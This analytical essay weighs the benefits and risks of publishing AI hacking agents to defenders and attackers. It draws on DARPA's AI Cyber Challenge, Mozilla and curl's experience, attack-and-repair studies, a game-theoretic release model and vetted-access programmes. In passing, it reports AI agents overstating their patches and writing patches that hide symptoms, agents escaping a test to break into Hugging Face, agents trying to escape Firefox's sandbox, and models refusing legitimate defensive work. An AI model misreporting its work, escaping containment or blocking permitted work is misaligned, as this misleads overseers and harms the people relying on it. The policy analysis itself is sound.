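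There is good reason to expect new attackers too, particularly after the RAND test of April 2026. But public accounts of real attacks rarely show that an operator couldn't hack before using an agent. Many people left their ARTEX consoles open without a password, which might suggest inexperience, but some may have been researchers or careless professionals.

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how the two effects could compare. To succeed, each attempt has to get in, reach the important systems and produce a profit. The table gives the chance of each step working if the earlier ones have.

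| Attacker | Attempts a month | Gets in | Reaches important systems | Profits | Successes a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner alone | 2 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 0.002 |
| Beginner with an agent | 50 | 60% | 40% | 20% | 2.4 |
| Professional alone | 2 | 60% | 50% | 80% | 0.48 |
| Professional with an agent | 50 | 60% | 40% | 80% | 9.6 |

The agent multiplies a beginner's successes by 1,200 and a professional's by 20, but it adds more successes per professional (about 9 a month) than per beginner (2.4) because professionals are better at making money from a break-in. Nearly four beginners would have to take up hacking to add as much harm as one professional who adopts the agent. But there are far more potential beginners than professional criminals, so even a small fraction of them could eventually add more harm in total.

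Investigators could check their own records for signs that released agents have lowered the skill an attacker needs. If agents mainly help existing attackers, already known groups should hit more victims. If agents bring in newcomers, more intrusions should come from people with no traceable history, and more of those people should break in but fail to make money. Neither count would be exact, because attackers often change names and servers.

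## What defenders gain from release

People who publish attack agents usually claim four benefits for defenders: cheap testing, reproducible research, better detection rules and faster repairs. There is some evidence for all four, but most of the measured gains went to people who had built the agents themselves or had private access to them, so those gains don't show that publishing the agents was necessary.

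### Testing, research and detection

A penetration test takes skilled people days, and many small organisations never buy one. RAND's test of Claude Code suggests that an agent can be far cheaper. A volunteer who looks after a charity's computers could in principle download a free agent, connect it to a cheap model and find out which of the charity's systems an outsider could break into.

It isn't clear how many such people do this. Most of the lawful users of ARTEX and Cairn that researchers have described were professional testers. An inexperienced user might believe an agent's false findings or let it stray outside the permitted scope. A hosted testing service can check the findings and restrict the targets without giving customers a copy of the agent. Public code is still useful to people who can't afford such a service or can't let an outside company into their network.

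The case for public code is stronger in research. Nobody can properly check a claim about an agent without running it, and the developers of APT-Agent could compare it with PentestGPT only because they had both. But publishing everything can spoil the research, because future models may learn the test tasks and solutions in training and then recall the answers instead of working them out. Heldt and colleagues therefore published anonymised results and the scripts that turn them into tables, which lets anyone check the arithmetic. To rerun an experiment, other researchers have to request controlled access to the test environments. An established institute would probably get access more easily than a student working alone.

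Companies that write detection rules can work from a private copy of the agent. One odd advantage of public release is that users of the same agent leave similar traces, such as the icon researchers used to count ARTEX consoles. Attackers who each wrote their own harness would have less in common. This is a poor reason to publish an agent, though, because publishing gives attackers a better tool just to make them easier to recognise.

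Publishing the detector can also help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give the example of Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles. After a detector removed the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector trained on many new examples. An attacker with the detector could filter articles the same way before publishing them.

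### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the largest public test of automated repair, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final. Each had built a "cyber reasoning system", which searches source code for flaws, proves each one with an input that triggers it, and writes a fix. These systems do part of an attack agent's job, but they don't break into networks.

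The organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge planted 63 flaws in copies of real open-source projects and left the competing systems to run unattended for about 143 hours. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the finalists together found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the shares were 37% found and 25% patched. A patch took 45 minutes on average.

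DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task, but tasks included proving that a flaw exists and correctly judging somebody else's report, as well as repairing flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists total spending of $359,000 on computing and models, of which $82,000 went on models. Dividing the total by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300 each. That figure overstates the cost of one patch because several teams often repaired the same flaw and the money also paid for other work, but it leaves out two years of development.

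Many automatic patches are also wrong. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, gave the planted flaws to Claude Code and a simpler patching agent. Claude Code's patches for 53 flaws passed every automatic check, but human experts rejected 20 of them. The experts also rejected 26 of the simpler agent's 57. Some patches hid the symptom, for example by capping the repetitions in an endless loop without correcting its cause. One stopped a crash but gave images the wrong colours at the edges. The better competition systems still got 16% to 21% of their patches wrong, so someone who knows the project has to read each one.

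The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, Zhang and colleagues counted 25, and Woeste reports 27 candidates in *Hack to the Future*. Outside engineers reproduced all 27, but some were not security problems under the affected project's own rules, and another automated tool had already found one. The totals probably differ because the sources counted at different stages of this checking.

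All seven teams published their systems, four of them on the day DARPA announced the results. More than half a year later, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the systems largely unusable outside the original teams. The winner, Atlantis, needed more than 20 cloud machines and a competition environment that no longer existed. A few teams had made simpler versions, including Trail of Bits, which came second and offered one "suitable for use by individuals".

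Chin and colleagues then built a common platform for such systems that works without the competition's cloud. They moved Atlantis to it and found 10 previously unknown bugs in 8 projects, 3 of them severe. Diecks (2026) reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the Open Source Security Foundation took on the platform in April 2026. The team behind another finalist, FuzzingBrain, has since reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Woeste writes that maintainers have confirmed 43 of these and fixed 36.

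These repairs help everyone who uses the software. However, the finalists' own teams did most of the reported work, and Chin and several co-authors are at Georgia Tech, which helped build Atlantis. The teams could have done this work without publishing anything. Code that defenders couldn't get running presumably didn't help many attackers either. ARTEX was much easier to use, and both defenders and attackers used it. Making an agent easy to install makes it more useful to a small charity, but also to an unskilled criminal.

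### Firefox and Claude Mythos Preview

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Mozilla had early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, so it got this benefit while the model was unavailable to the public.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains how the 423 bugs were found. Mythos Preview found 271 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported 41. Mozilla's staff found the other 111, about a third of them with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third by older methods. AI therefore found at least about 345 bugs, roughly four-fifths of the total.

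The number counts repairs, not attacks prevented. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, but it bases that rating on how the program crashes and doesn't usually test whether an attacker could exploit the bug. One bug is rarely enough to take over Firefox, because the browser has several layers of protection. The agents' logs helped Mozilla judge those layers, because it could see the agents repeatedly trying to escape by a route that an earlier design change had closed.

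A published attack agent would not have saved Mozilla much work. Its engineers built their own harness on top of their existing testing software, and had already found many flaws with Claude Opus 4.6, a model anyone could use. They write that other projects may be able to reuse a harness, but not the surrounding system that removes duplicates, ranks the findings and tracks each one until users have the fix. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Few open-source projects have nearly that many people, and a free harness would only help them find more bugs.

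### What the findings cost curl

curl has far fewer maintainers than Firefox, and its experience with AI has been harder. After the false reports of 2025, the quality improved quickly. By April 2026, about 15% to 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, as before AI, according to Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, added that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was already more than twice that of earlier years.

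Users benefited from this. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) describes a June release that fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old. But Stenberg (2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*) said in an October talk that assessing a report takes hours to days, that reports rarely include a fix, and that writing the fix is usually quick once the maintainers have confirmed the flaw. Later that month, curl received about 10 reports a day for a while, which would have taken 20 hours of work a day even at two hours each.

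In response, the maintainers have asked people since October 26 to report flaws of low or medium severity in public and keep only high and critical ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says that more than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity, and that openness lets anyone help assess them. He describes the change as a matter of survival for the project. The drawback is that attackers can read about a minor flaw before there is a fix, and the FBI has warned that agents combine weaknesses that do little damage alone.

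curl also joined a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects on its own computers. On November 5 it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email, many with a suggested patch. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, notes that Anthropic itself rated 44 of them as low severity. By November 14, the maintainers had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered nearly all the rest ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg's weekly newsletter. That is a lot of checking for five flaws. Still, a project short of money and people got a thorough scan without having to run an agent. Stenberg thinks other people with capable models would probably have found the same flaws anyway.

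Users then have to install the fixes, which can take far longer than writing them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* reports that, according to an official at ARPA-H, the health research agency that co-funded the AI Cyber Challenge, healthcare organisations take 491 days on average to patch software. The competition systems wrote a patch in 45 minutes, so making them ten times as fast would hardly shorten the time a hospital is exposed.

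### Attack and repair on flaws with no public fix

A model that repairs a well-known flaw may only be reproducing the published fix from its training data. In the October 2026 study, Heldt and colleagues reduced this problem by building five test environments around flaws with no public advisory or fix. They had reported some of these flaws privately to vendors who had not yet patched them, and one environment used a protocol variant they created for the test.

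Seven AI systems tried to exploit the flaws and to repair them, with three hours for each task. The researchers' automatic tests scored each attempt from 0 to 1. A repair earned credit only if the software still worked.

| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.190 | 0 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 |

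Repair scored higher than attack in two environments and lower in three. The scores are not on a common scale, so the D1 result doesn't show that AI is seven times as good at attacking as at repairing. The repair scores of zero in C and D0 are easier to interpret. No system made an acceptable repair in either environment, although some made progress with an attack.

The balance between attack and repair also depended on the system. Claude Code with Opus 5 averaged 0.600 for attack and 0.217 for repair, while OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.133 and 0.233. In two further environments, which tested weaknesses in cryptography, repair did better. An author therefore can't assume that the same agent will help attackers and defenders equally, or that a result for one model will hold for another.

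In another experiment, Heldt and colleagues let an AI attacker and defender take turns on the same software. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. The rules favoured the attacker, who could read the patch and won if the patch broke the software. The researchers examined the patches from only five rounds in detail, so the figure doesn't show how often an attacker got past a working repair.

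The systems also often overstated their own repairs. In the five environments, they claimed a complete repair in 12 cases with a known score, and 9 of these scored below full marks. A security team would probably test the patch again, but someone without one, such as the charity's volunteer, might believe the agent and stop looking.

Heldt and colleagues chose software they knew well rather than a random sample, and five environments are too few to support a general conclusion. Still, their results are evidence against the idea that defenders will automatically benefit from a tool that finds flaws both for them and for attackers.

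### When publication helps attackers more

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages for fear of misuse. In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe noted that both OpenAI and its critics had borrowed their arguments from the debate over disclosing software flaws, and asked whether those arguments apply to other kinds of knowledge.

Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps attackers and defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have had the knowledge anyway or can't use it. The same is true of defenders, but they also need a solution that works and that they can get to everyone at risk. Shevlane and Dafoe think publishing software flaws often helps security because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically.

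A 2003 paper explained how to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was for each building to give up its master-key system. Locksmiths called the author irresponsible, but publishing such weaknesses was normal in his own field, computer security. The weaknesses that attack agents exploit are often more like those locks than like ordinary software flaws, because each organisation has to correct its own settings and passwords. However, an agent also helps defenders find what needs correcting, which makes it more useful to them than the paper was to a landlord.

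Publication makes the most difference to people who can use a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". For a paper about an attack agent, the zone consists mainly of competent programmers, but the evidence on novices suggests that it extends to near-beginners for a finished agent with a convenient console. Some defenders are in the zone too, but besides the skill to run the agent, they need the time and authority to fix what it finds.

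Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason is that AI often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. That reason applies less to attack agents, which mostly target computers.

They also reject the common excuses that somebody else will soon publish similar work and that the work adds little to what is already public. In their view, authors should instead ask what they would want the whole field to decide. This seems right when an author merely expects a similar agent to appear, but too strict when people can already download an equivalent.

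### The oracle's gambit

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the October study, turn part of this argument into a mathematical model. The players are a laboratory with a new AI model, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first and can release the AI model to both sides at once, give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker, or withhold it from both.

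The defender and attacker then race over one or more flaws. The defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, test it and ship it, after which users take nine weeks to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or can work backwards from the shipped fix. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better model makes each attempt likelier to succeed. The attacker does damage every week that he uses a working exploit, in proportion to the share of users who have not installed the fix. The laboratory wants to limit this damage but also pays for delay:

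laboratory's payoff = defender's welfare − (weekly cost of delay × weeks withheld from the attacker)

The main result follows from the different number of steps. If a step succeeds with probability *p* each week, it takes 1/*p* weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues estimate that an attacker with Claude Opus 4.6 finds a flaw with weekly probability 0.22 and writes an exploit with weekly probability 0.14, so the two steps take an average of 1/0.22 + 1/0.14, or about 11.7 weeks. The same calculation with their other estimates gives the following times for a single flaw.

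| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a fix after | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds up both, but the attacker saves 4.6 weeks and the defender only 3. Giving it to the defender first reverses the order. In the full model, which includes two flaws, the laboratory does best by giving the defender 24 weeks of exclusive access, which makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than immediate public release does. Landolt and colleagues then varied their estimates at random, and early access for defenders remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on which models they compared.

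The figure of 24 weeks is much less certain than the general result. The success probabilities come from a language model, GPT-5.1, role-playing five security experts, and the researchers chose the penalty for delay. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start falls to 12 weeks. The analysis also leaves out rival laboratories and treats defenders as a single player who always gets the early access and can see how far the attacker has got.

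An agent's author has less control than the laboratory, because she can delay her harness but not the models that other people will connect to it. If a competent attacker could write an equivalent in a week, delaying release gives defenders only about a week to prepare for him, however long she waits. It gives them more time against attackers who depend on finished tools.

Giving an agent to vetted users first helps some defenders more than others. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who installs the update benefits, so a few vetted users can protect millions of people. When an agent finds a reused password at a hospital, only the hospital can change it, so early access doesn't help the hospital unless it is one of the vetted users. Wider access is therefore most valuable for fixing local mistakes like this, which agents often exploit, although a hosted testing service could reach many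 of these organisations without anyone publishing the agent's code.

### The assumptions that decide the balance

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 small organisations each have one weakness that an agent could find, and that attackers would break into 50 of them this year without the agent. If its release would otherwise double that number to 100, half of the organisations would have to use the agent to fix their weaknesses before attackers exploited them just to bring the number back to 50.

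If release multiplies attackers' reach by *k*, the share of organisations that must fix their systems in time to offset this is 1 − 1/*k*. That is two-thirds if release triples their reach, but only about 9% if it adds a tenth. The required share therefore depends heavily on whether attackers already have something similar.

Only repairs made before the attack count towards that share. An organisation that runs the agent on the first day but takes 491 days to install a fix gains little. The calculation also assumes that organisations using the agent are as exposed as the others. Those with staff to run it are probably better protected already, so the required share would be higher. But a repair to shared software such as curl can also protect many organisations that never run the agent.

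Nobody has measured what share of organisations run a published agent on their own systems and then fix what it finds. An author who expects defenders to benefit could try the agent with a few dozen small organisations before release and count the completed repairs. If few of them complete any repairs with the author's help, many strangers are unlikely to do so alone. Even after a successful trial, a hosted service could do more good than a release if it reached most of the same defenders without giving attackers a copy.

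## Withholding parts and vetting users

An engineer who finds that a factory code opens a keypad lock can post a video of it with the keys blurred. Viewers will learn that the lock is unsafe, but only those who guess the code will be able to open one. Researchers who build an attack agent can likewise withhold some parts, release them later, or give them only to people they have vetted. How much this protects anyone depends on how easily outsiders can supply the missing parts.

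### Ways to publish less than everything

The Partnership on AI has collected the main options for AI research in general. The last column of the table shows how they apply to attack agents.

| Option | What it protects | Weakness for an attack agent |
|---|---|---|
| Publish some parts and keep others | Whatever readers can't rebuild from the published parts | A programmer or a coding model may be able to rebuild the rest |
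| Publish weaker versions first | Time to watch for misuse | Users can connect a weak version to a stronger model |
| Announce a date and wait for it | Time to prepare | Defenders may not use the time |
| Wait for an event, such as somebody else's similar release | Attackers don't get the agent from this author first | Several authors may publish at once when the event comes |
| Share with selected people | Defenders can use the agent before attackers | One of them may leak a copy |
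| Run the agent as a service | The author keeps the code and can watch for abuse | Somebody has to pay for the service and check its users |

The Partnership expects these options mostly to make misuse slower and less convenient, not to prevent it permanently. In its example, an organisation publishes only the parts it considers safe, and a student works out the rest. Withholding also hinders honest researchers, who can't check or build on work they can't run. The author may lose credit if somebody else publishes first. The Partnership suggests protecting that credit by publishing a hash of the paper, as Anthropic does with details of unfixed flaws, or by asking a journal to accept the paper now and print it later.

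Releasing weaker versions first works better for models than for harnesses, because turning a small model into a large one requires expensive training.

### What researchers release

*Recognition Without Mitigation* examined 54 prototype attack agents and what the researchers who built them said about ethics. The researchers published code for 21 of the prototypes (39%) and prompts for another 6. Happe and Cito, who have released versions of the study under several titles, searched an academic database in June 2026 and kept 35 of the 215 results. They then went through 186 papers that cited either of two early works on attack agents, one of them their own, and added 19 that the database search had missed. To qualify, a paper had to present an agent that carried out attacks and report how well it did. The audit included Happe and Cito's own papers.

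Most of the 54 papers discuss ethics, 20 in a separate section and 17 elsewhere. Forty-nine report at least one measure to protect the laboratory, such as an isolated network, but only 8 report a specific measure to protect anybody else, such as restricting access to the agent or giving defenders advice that applies to agents in particular. Four weigh the harms against the benefits and explain the decision to go ahead. Two mention that future models could make the agent more open to abuse. Some authors may have taken precautions they didn't report, which an audit of papers can't detect.

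That uncertainty is greatest for the 27 papers that published neither code nor prompts. Only 4 describe this as a precaution. The other 23 don't mention availability, so the reason may have been caution, lack of time or hope of selling the software.

Papers that published no code or prompts offered protective measures or advice less often (7 of 27) than papers that published some (11 of 27), though the difference could be chance. In the first group, withholding the agent was the only specific protection that Happe and Cito found.

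They didn't investigate whether other people had rebuilt the withheld agents, and an attacker who had rebuilt one would have no reason to announce it. The 6 agents with published prompts would probably be the easiest to rebuild, since a coding model could write a basic harness around the prompts. Withholding those prompts might have given more protection than withholding the code did.

### MobileCybench's partial release

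Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MOBILECYBENCH*, divided their release more carefully. MobileCybench is a benchmark, or standard set of tests, that measures how well agents find flaws in 13 Android apps. Each of its 495 automatic checks shows whether an agent's attack broke one rule that an app should enforce, such as that users can't read each other's private files. While building and running the benchmark, the researchers found 23 previously unreported flaws and told the maintainers about all of them. The maintainers have confirmed 12 and fixed 7 of those.

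Zhang and colleagues published the harness, the checks, the apps set up for testing, and paired vulnerable and repaired versions for 5 flaws that were already public. They withheld the agents' exploits, the run logs and the paired versions for the other flaws, which they will add as fixes come out. They applied the ordinary rule for single exploits only to the parts of the release that would give away an exploit, so they could publish the rest without waiting.

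Someone could still use the published parts to recreate some of the withheld ones. All five agents in the study found the same four flaws, and three flaws account for 57 of the 124 successful runs. Each of those runs had at most two hours. Anyone with access to one of those agents could probably find the most common flaws again, some of which may still be unfixed. But the apps are public, so an attacker could have tested them without the benchmark. Publishing the benchmark mainly saves an attacker the work of setting up the apps.

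The checks may matter more for self-improving agents. A maintainer can tell real reports from false ones by running the reported exploit and seeing whether it breaks any of the rules. An agent could presumably use the same checks to score itself while practising on the apps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark for attack agents is dual-use, and say they followed two earlier benchmarks in deciding to publish.

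Their results also suggest that keeping source code secret may protect little. They tried 125 combinations of agent, app and type of attacker. The agents succeeded in 41 when they had the source and in 36 when they had only the finished app, whose code was hard to read. Without the source, however, the agents found only 12 different flaws instead of 17. All 13 apps are open source, so the models may have seen the code in training, and secrecy could work better for a private program. Happe and colleagues nevertheless warn that language models can reconstruct source code from a finished program. An author who publishes an agent only in finished form should therefore not count on keeping its design secret.

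### Conference rules that require both openness and care

Researchers who withhold part of their work may have trouble getting their paper published. USENIX Security, one of the main academic security conferences, made sharing code and data mandatory for 2026. secartifacts, a site about the code and data behind security research, says in its *Ethics and open science policy* that authors who don't publish theirs permanently face immediate rejection, even if the conference has already accepted the paper.

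In its call for artifacts, USENIX accepts ethical concerns as a reason to withhold material and gives zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the vendor doesn't know about, as an example. Authors still have to publish the rest. An attack agent isn't a zero-day exploit, so its author would have to persuade the organisers that the exception applies to it too.

The conference also had the most detailed ethics rules of the six conferences that Happe and Cito compared for 2026. Authors had to identify the people their work might affect, weigh the harms against the benefits, and either reduce the harms or list those that remained. Only USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy required every paper to have a separate ethics section, and 20 of the 54 audited papers would have met that requirement. None of the six required every paper to discuss misuse, though all six could reject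 a paper over its ethics.

For 2027, USENIX requires every submission to have an appendix on open science but only recommends one on ethics. Reviewers will still judge the ethics of each paper and can reject it on those grounds. In its preliminary call, USENIX says that authors should deal with ethical questions before starting the research, and that most papers using established methods will need little ethical analysis. This approach is reasonable for ordinary papers but a poor default for attack agents, because an author could meet the formal requirements by explaining in detail how to get the agent without discussing the harm it might do to strangers.

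The Partnership on AI foresaw that a conference requiring publication of data could reject a paper because the team withheld its data for safety. One solution would be for the conference to examine the material confidentially. USENIX already required authors for its 2026 conference to make their material available during review or address the problem in the open science appendix, and it has a committee that evaluates artifacts. If that committee could run a dangerous agent in private, readers would know that someone independent had checked the results, and the author wouldn't have to publish the code.

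### From GPT-2 to Project Glasswing

OpenAI made staged release well known in AI. In February 2019 it published a small version of GPT-2 and withheld the largest. In August, two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of that size, so withholding the original had delayed public access to such a model by about six months. OpenAI released the original in November.

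In 2022 Shevlane, who had earlier written with Dafoe about the risks of publishing AI research, proposed structured access, which avoids handing out copies. Happe and colleagues describe it as offering dangerous capabilities only through a controlled service, where the owner can record, monitor and restrict their use. A staged release normally ends with everybody having a copy, whereas the owner of a service can check users before letting them in and can still turn them away years later.

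In April 2026, Anthropic applied this approach on a large scale to an AI model's hacking abilities. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners that received Claude Mythos Preview, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use. The company argued that defenders needed to start early because similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. In June, CyberScoop reported that about 150 organisations in 15 countries were joining.

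On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Fable 5 came with protections that passed some high-risk security requests to a weaker model. On October 6, Anthropic let individual defenders apply for a Mythos model with fewer restrictions. That was 26 weeks after the announcement, close to the 24 weeks of exclusive access that did best in Landolt and colleagues' mathematical model. But the defenders' head start in that model ended when attackers got the same AI, whereas Anthropic still tries to keep attackers out.

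OpenAI also gives approved defenders models with fewer restrictions. It began a limited preview of one such model in May, announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The programme is now called Daybreak.

### Current terms

Both companies now divide their users into tiers. The table summarises the terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and of Daybreak, as OpenAI describes it.

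| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Decision normally within two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, building exploits and attack tools | 75 users; decision meant to take two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | 25 users; joint review with the US government |
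| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Much the same as Anthropic's Defense tier | Ordinary safeguards on the newest models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

Individuals applying to Anthropic need a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key. For the Red Team tier, Anthropic also asks for evidence such as having certified testers, and organisations must confirm that they run background checks. Anthropic keeps data on most members' use to look for abuse. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data are forbidden in every tier.

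The security requirements make sense because attackers using ARTEX stole AI accounts to run their attacks. An account with fewer safeguards would be even more valuable to them. A physical key keeps out a thief who has only the password.

Approval covers a member's own security work. Anthropic requires separate approval for work on behalf of customers, and doesn't yet allow products in which customers can give the model their own instructions. OpenAI bars members from passing Daybreak on to customers. An author could therefore publish a harness she had tested with one of these models, but each user would need their own approval to run it with the same access. Users without approval would have to use a model with ordinary safeguards or an open-weight one.

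### People the programmes leave out

Vetting lets a few companies decide who gets the best tools for defence. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It also notes that the companies doing the vetting earn money from the models they restrict, so safety may not be their only reason for choosing a customer.

Researchers who build attack agents are among those who may have difficulty getting vetted access. Anthropic's Red Team tier covers building attack tools, but individuals can't join. A university can apply as an organisation, but Anthropic's lists of acceptable evidence are written for companies' own testing teams, commercial testing firms and government teams. A student who wants to compare a new agent with older ones might have to use an open-weight model.

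Location and customers can also count against an applicant. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists factors such as local laws, the risk that somebody could force an organisation to hand over its access, and whether the organisation mainly serves the military, intelligence agencies or police. Daybreak isn't available in every region. Happe and colleagues worry that Europe and the Global South will depend on a few American and Chinese companies. They add that the US government opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos.

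A vetting programme has to reject some applicants to keep attackers out, but its mistakes are hard to correct. OpenAI removed some individuals' access because of a fault in its verification process, then told them to apply again. Its support staff can't overturn a refusal or explain the checks behind it. An independent appeals process would help, particularly for applicants who have no account manager.

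Vetting can also be quick. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes how Claude Code blocked a request and Anthropic granted approval a few days after registration.

Approved users can still meet refusals, however. Zhang and colleagues had verified access from Anthropic when they tested MobileCybench, but Claude Opus 4.8 still refused in 25% of its runs and Opus 5 in 42%. The tasks required working exploits, so users who wanted help with defence might have met fewer refusals. The tests also predate Anthropic's current tiers.

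### The refusal at Hugging Face

In July 2026, the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face wanted AI models to help analyse its log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the investigators first tried commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. With AI, they finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

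OpenAI had turned off the safeguards on the attacking model for its test, so the victim faced restrictions that the attacker did not. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making it harder to secure software. Hugging Face concludes more narrowly that defenders should choose a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an attack, and says the episode isn't an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Using its own machines also kept the passwords and keys in the log inside the company.

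Anthropic's Defense tier now covers this kind of investigation, so a company in the same position could get approval in advance. Applying after the attack begins would probably be too late, because even a two-day decision is slow when the attacker can move through several internal systems over a weekend, as happened at Hugging Face. A small organisation may not know that it should apply, and it may not have a machine that can run GLM-5.2 instead. AI companies could offer emergency access to victims of an attack, perhaps with an agency such as CISA confirming that the request is genuine.

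### Open-weight models and the value of a delay

An attacker whom Anthropic or OpenAI turns away can still use an open-weight model. Zhang and colleagues tested one, GLM-5.2, and their results give some idea of how far it trailed the closed models. The two middle columns show how many apps each agent successfully attacked in at least one of two tries, without seeing the source code.

| Model | From another app on the phone (13 apps) | From outside, with an ordinary account (12 apps) | Different flaws found in all tests |
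|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 2 | 2 | 6 |

GLM-5.2 did as well as the other models when attacking from outside the phone, but much worse when attacking from another app on it. The refusals probably lowered the Claude models' scores, so GLM-5.2 may be further behind them than the table shows. Thirteen apps are also too few for a precise comparison. Still, keeping attackers from using the best closed models seems to make some attacks harder but not others.

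Anthropic expects this protection to be temporary. When it expanded Project Glasswing, it wrote that cheap, fast models with powerful hacking abilities were "around the corner". Vetted access to a closed model gives defenders an advantage only until an open-weight model can do the same job. If such a model arrives in six months and an organisation spends two of them waiting for approval, it has four months left to find and fix its weaknesses.

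Once people can download an equivalent model, vetting no longer restrains attackers but can still delay defenders, so a company should relax its terms at that point. OpenAI's tiers already work roughly this way, though they depend on the model's age rather than on what is available elsewhere. For example, members of Daybreak Blue get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but not from the newer GPT-6.2 Sol.

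Happe and colleagues favour open-weight models because defenders can use and inspect them freely, but they advise companies to keep models with attack abilities closed and to check customers' identities. This advice is hard to follow now that general-purpose models are becoming good at hacking without special training. Applied strictly, it would keep nearly every highly capable model closed.

### What authors should do before release

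Harness developers can document what their own work adds, even though they can't decide which models become available. Happe and colleagues want each project to include a statement of dual-use risks, covering how much the work helps attackers compared with defenders, what safeguards it has, whether the developer can reverse the release, and how easily others can use the agent. Developers usually can't reverse the release of public code, as the developer of ARTEX found.

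A written assessment may not change what authors do. In the audit, 31 papers acknowledged that their work was dual-use, but 24 of them reported no specific measure against misuse. *Recognition Without Mitigation* predicts that this gap could persist under the new conference rules, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing possible harms. Happe and Cito would prefer authors to state what they have done to prevent each harm and which harms they accept. Reviewers could check a claim such as "we withheld the run logs" much more easily than a general promise to act responsibly.

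Happe and colleagues also ask for a threat model of the harness, an account of how somebody could misuse it or make it fail. The threat model would list the actions the harness should refuse and those it can't reliably prevent because the model is unpredictable, then describe what would happen if somebody altered the code. An attacker could use this as a list of safeguards to remove, but anyone with the source code can find them anyway, and an honest tester needs to know which limits are reliable.

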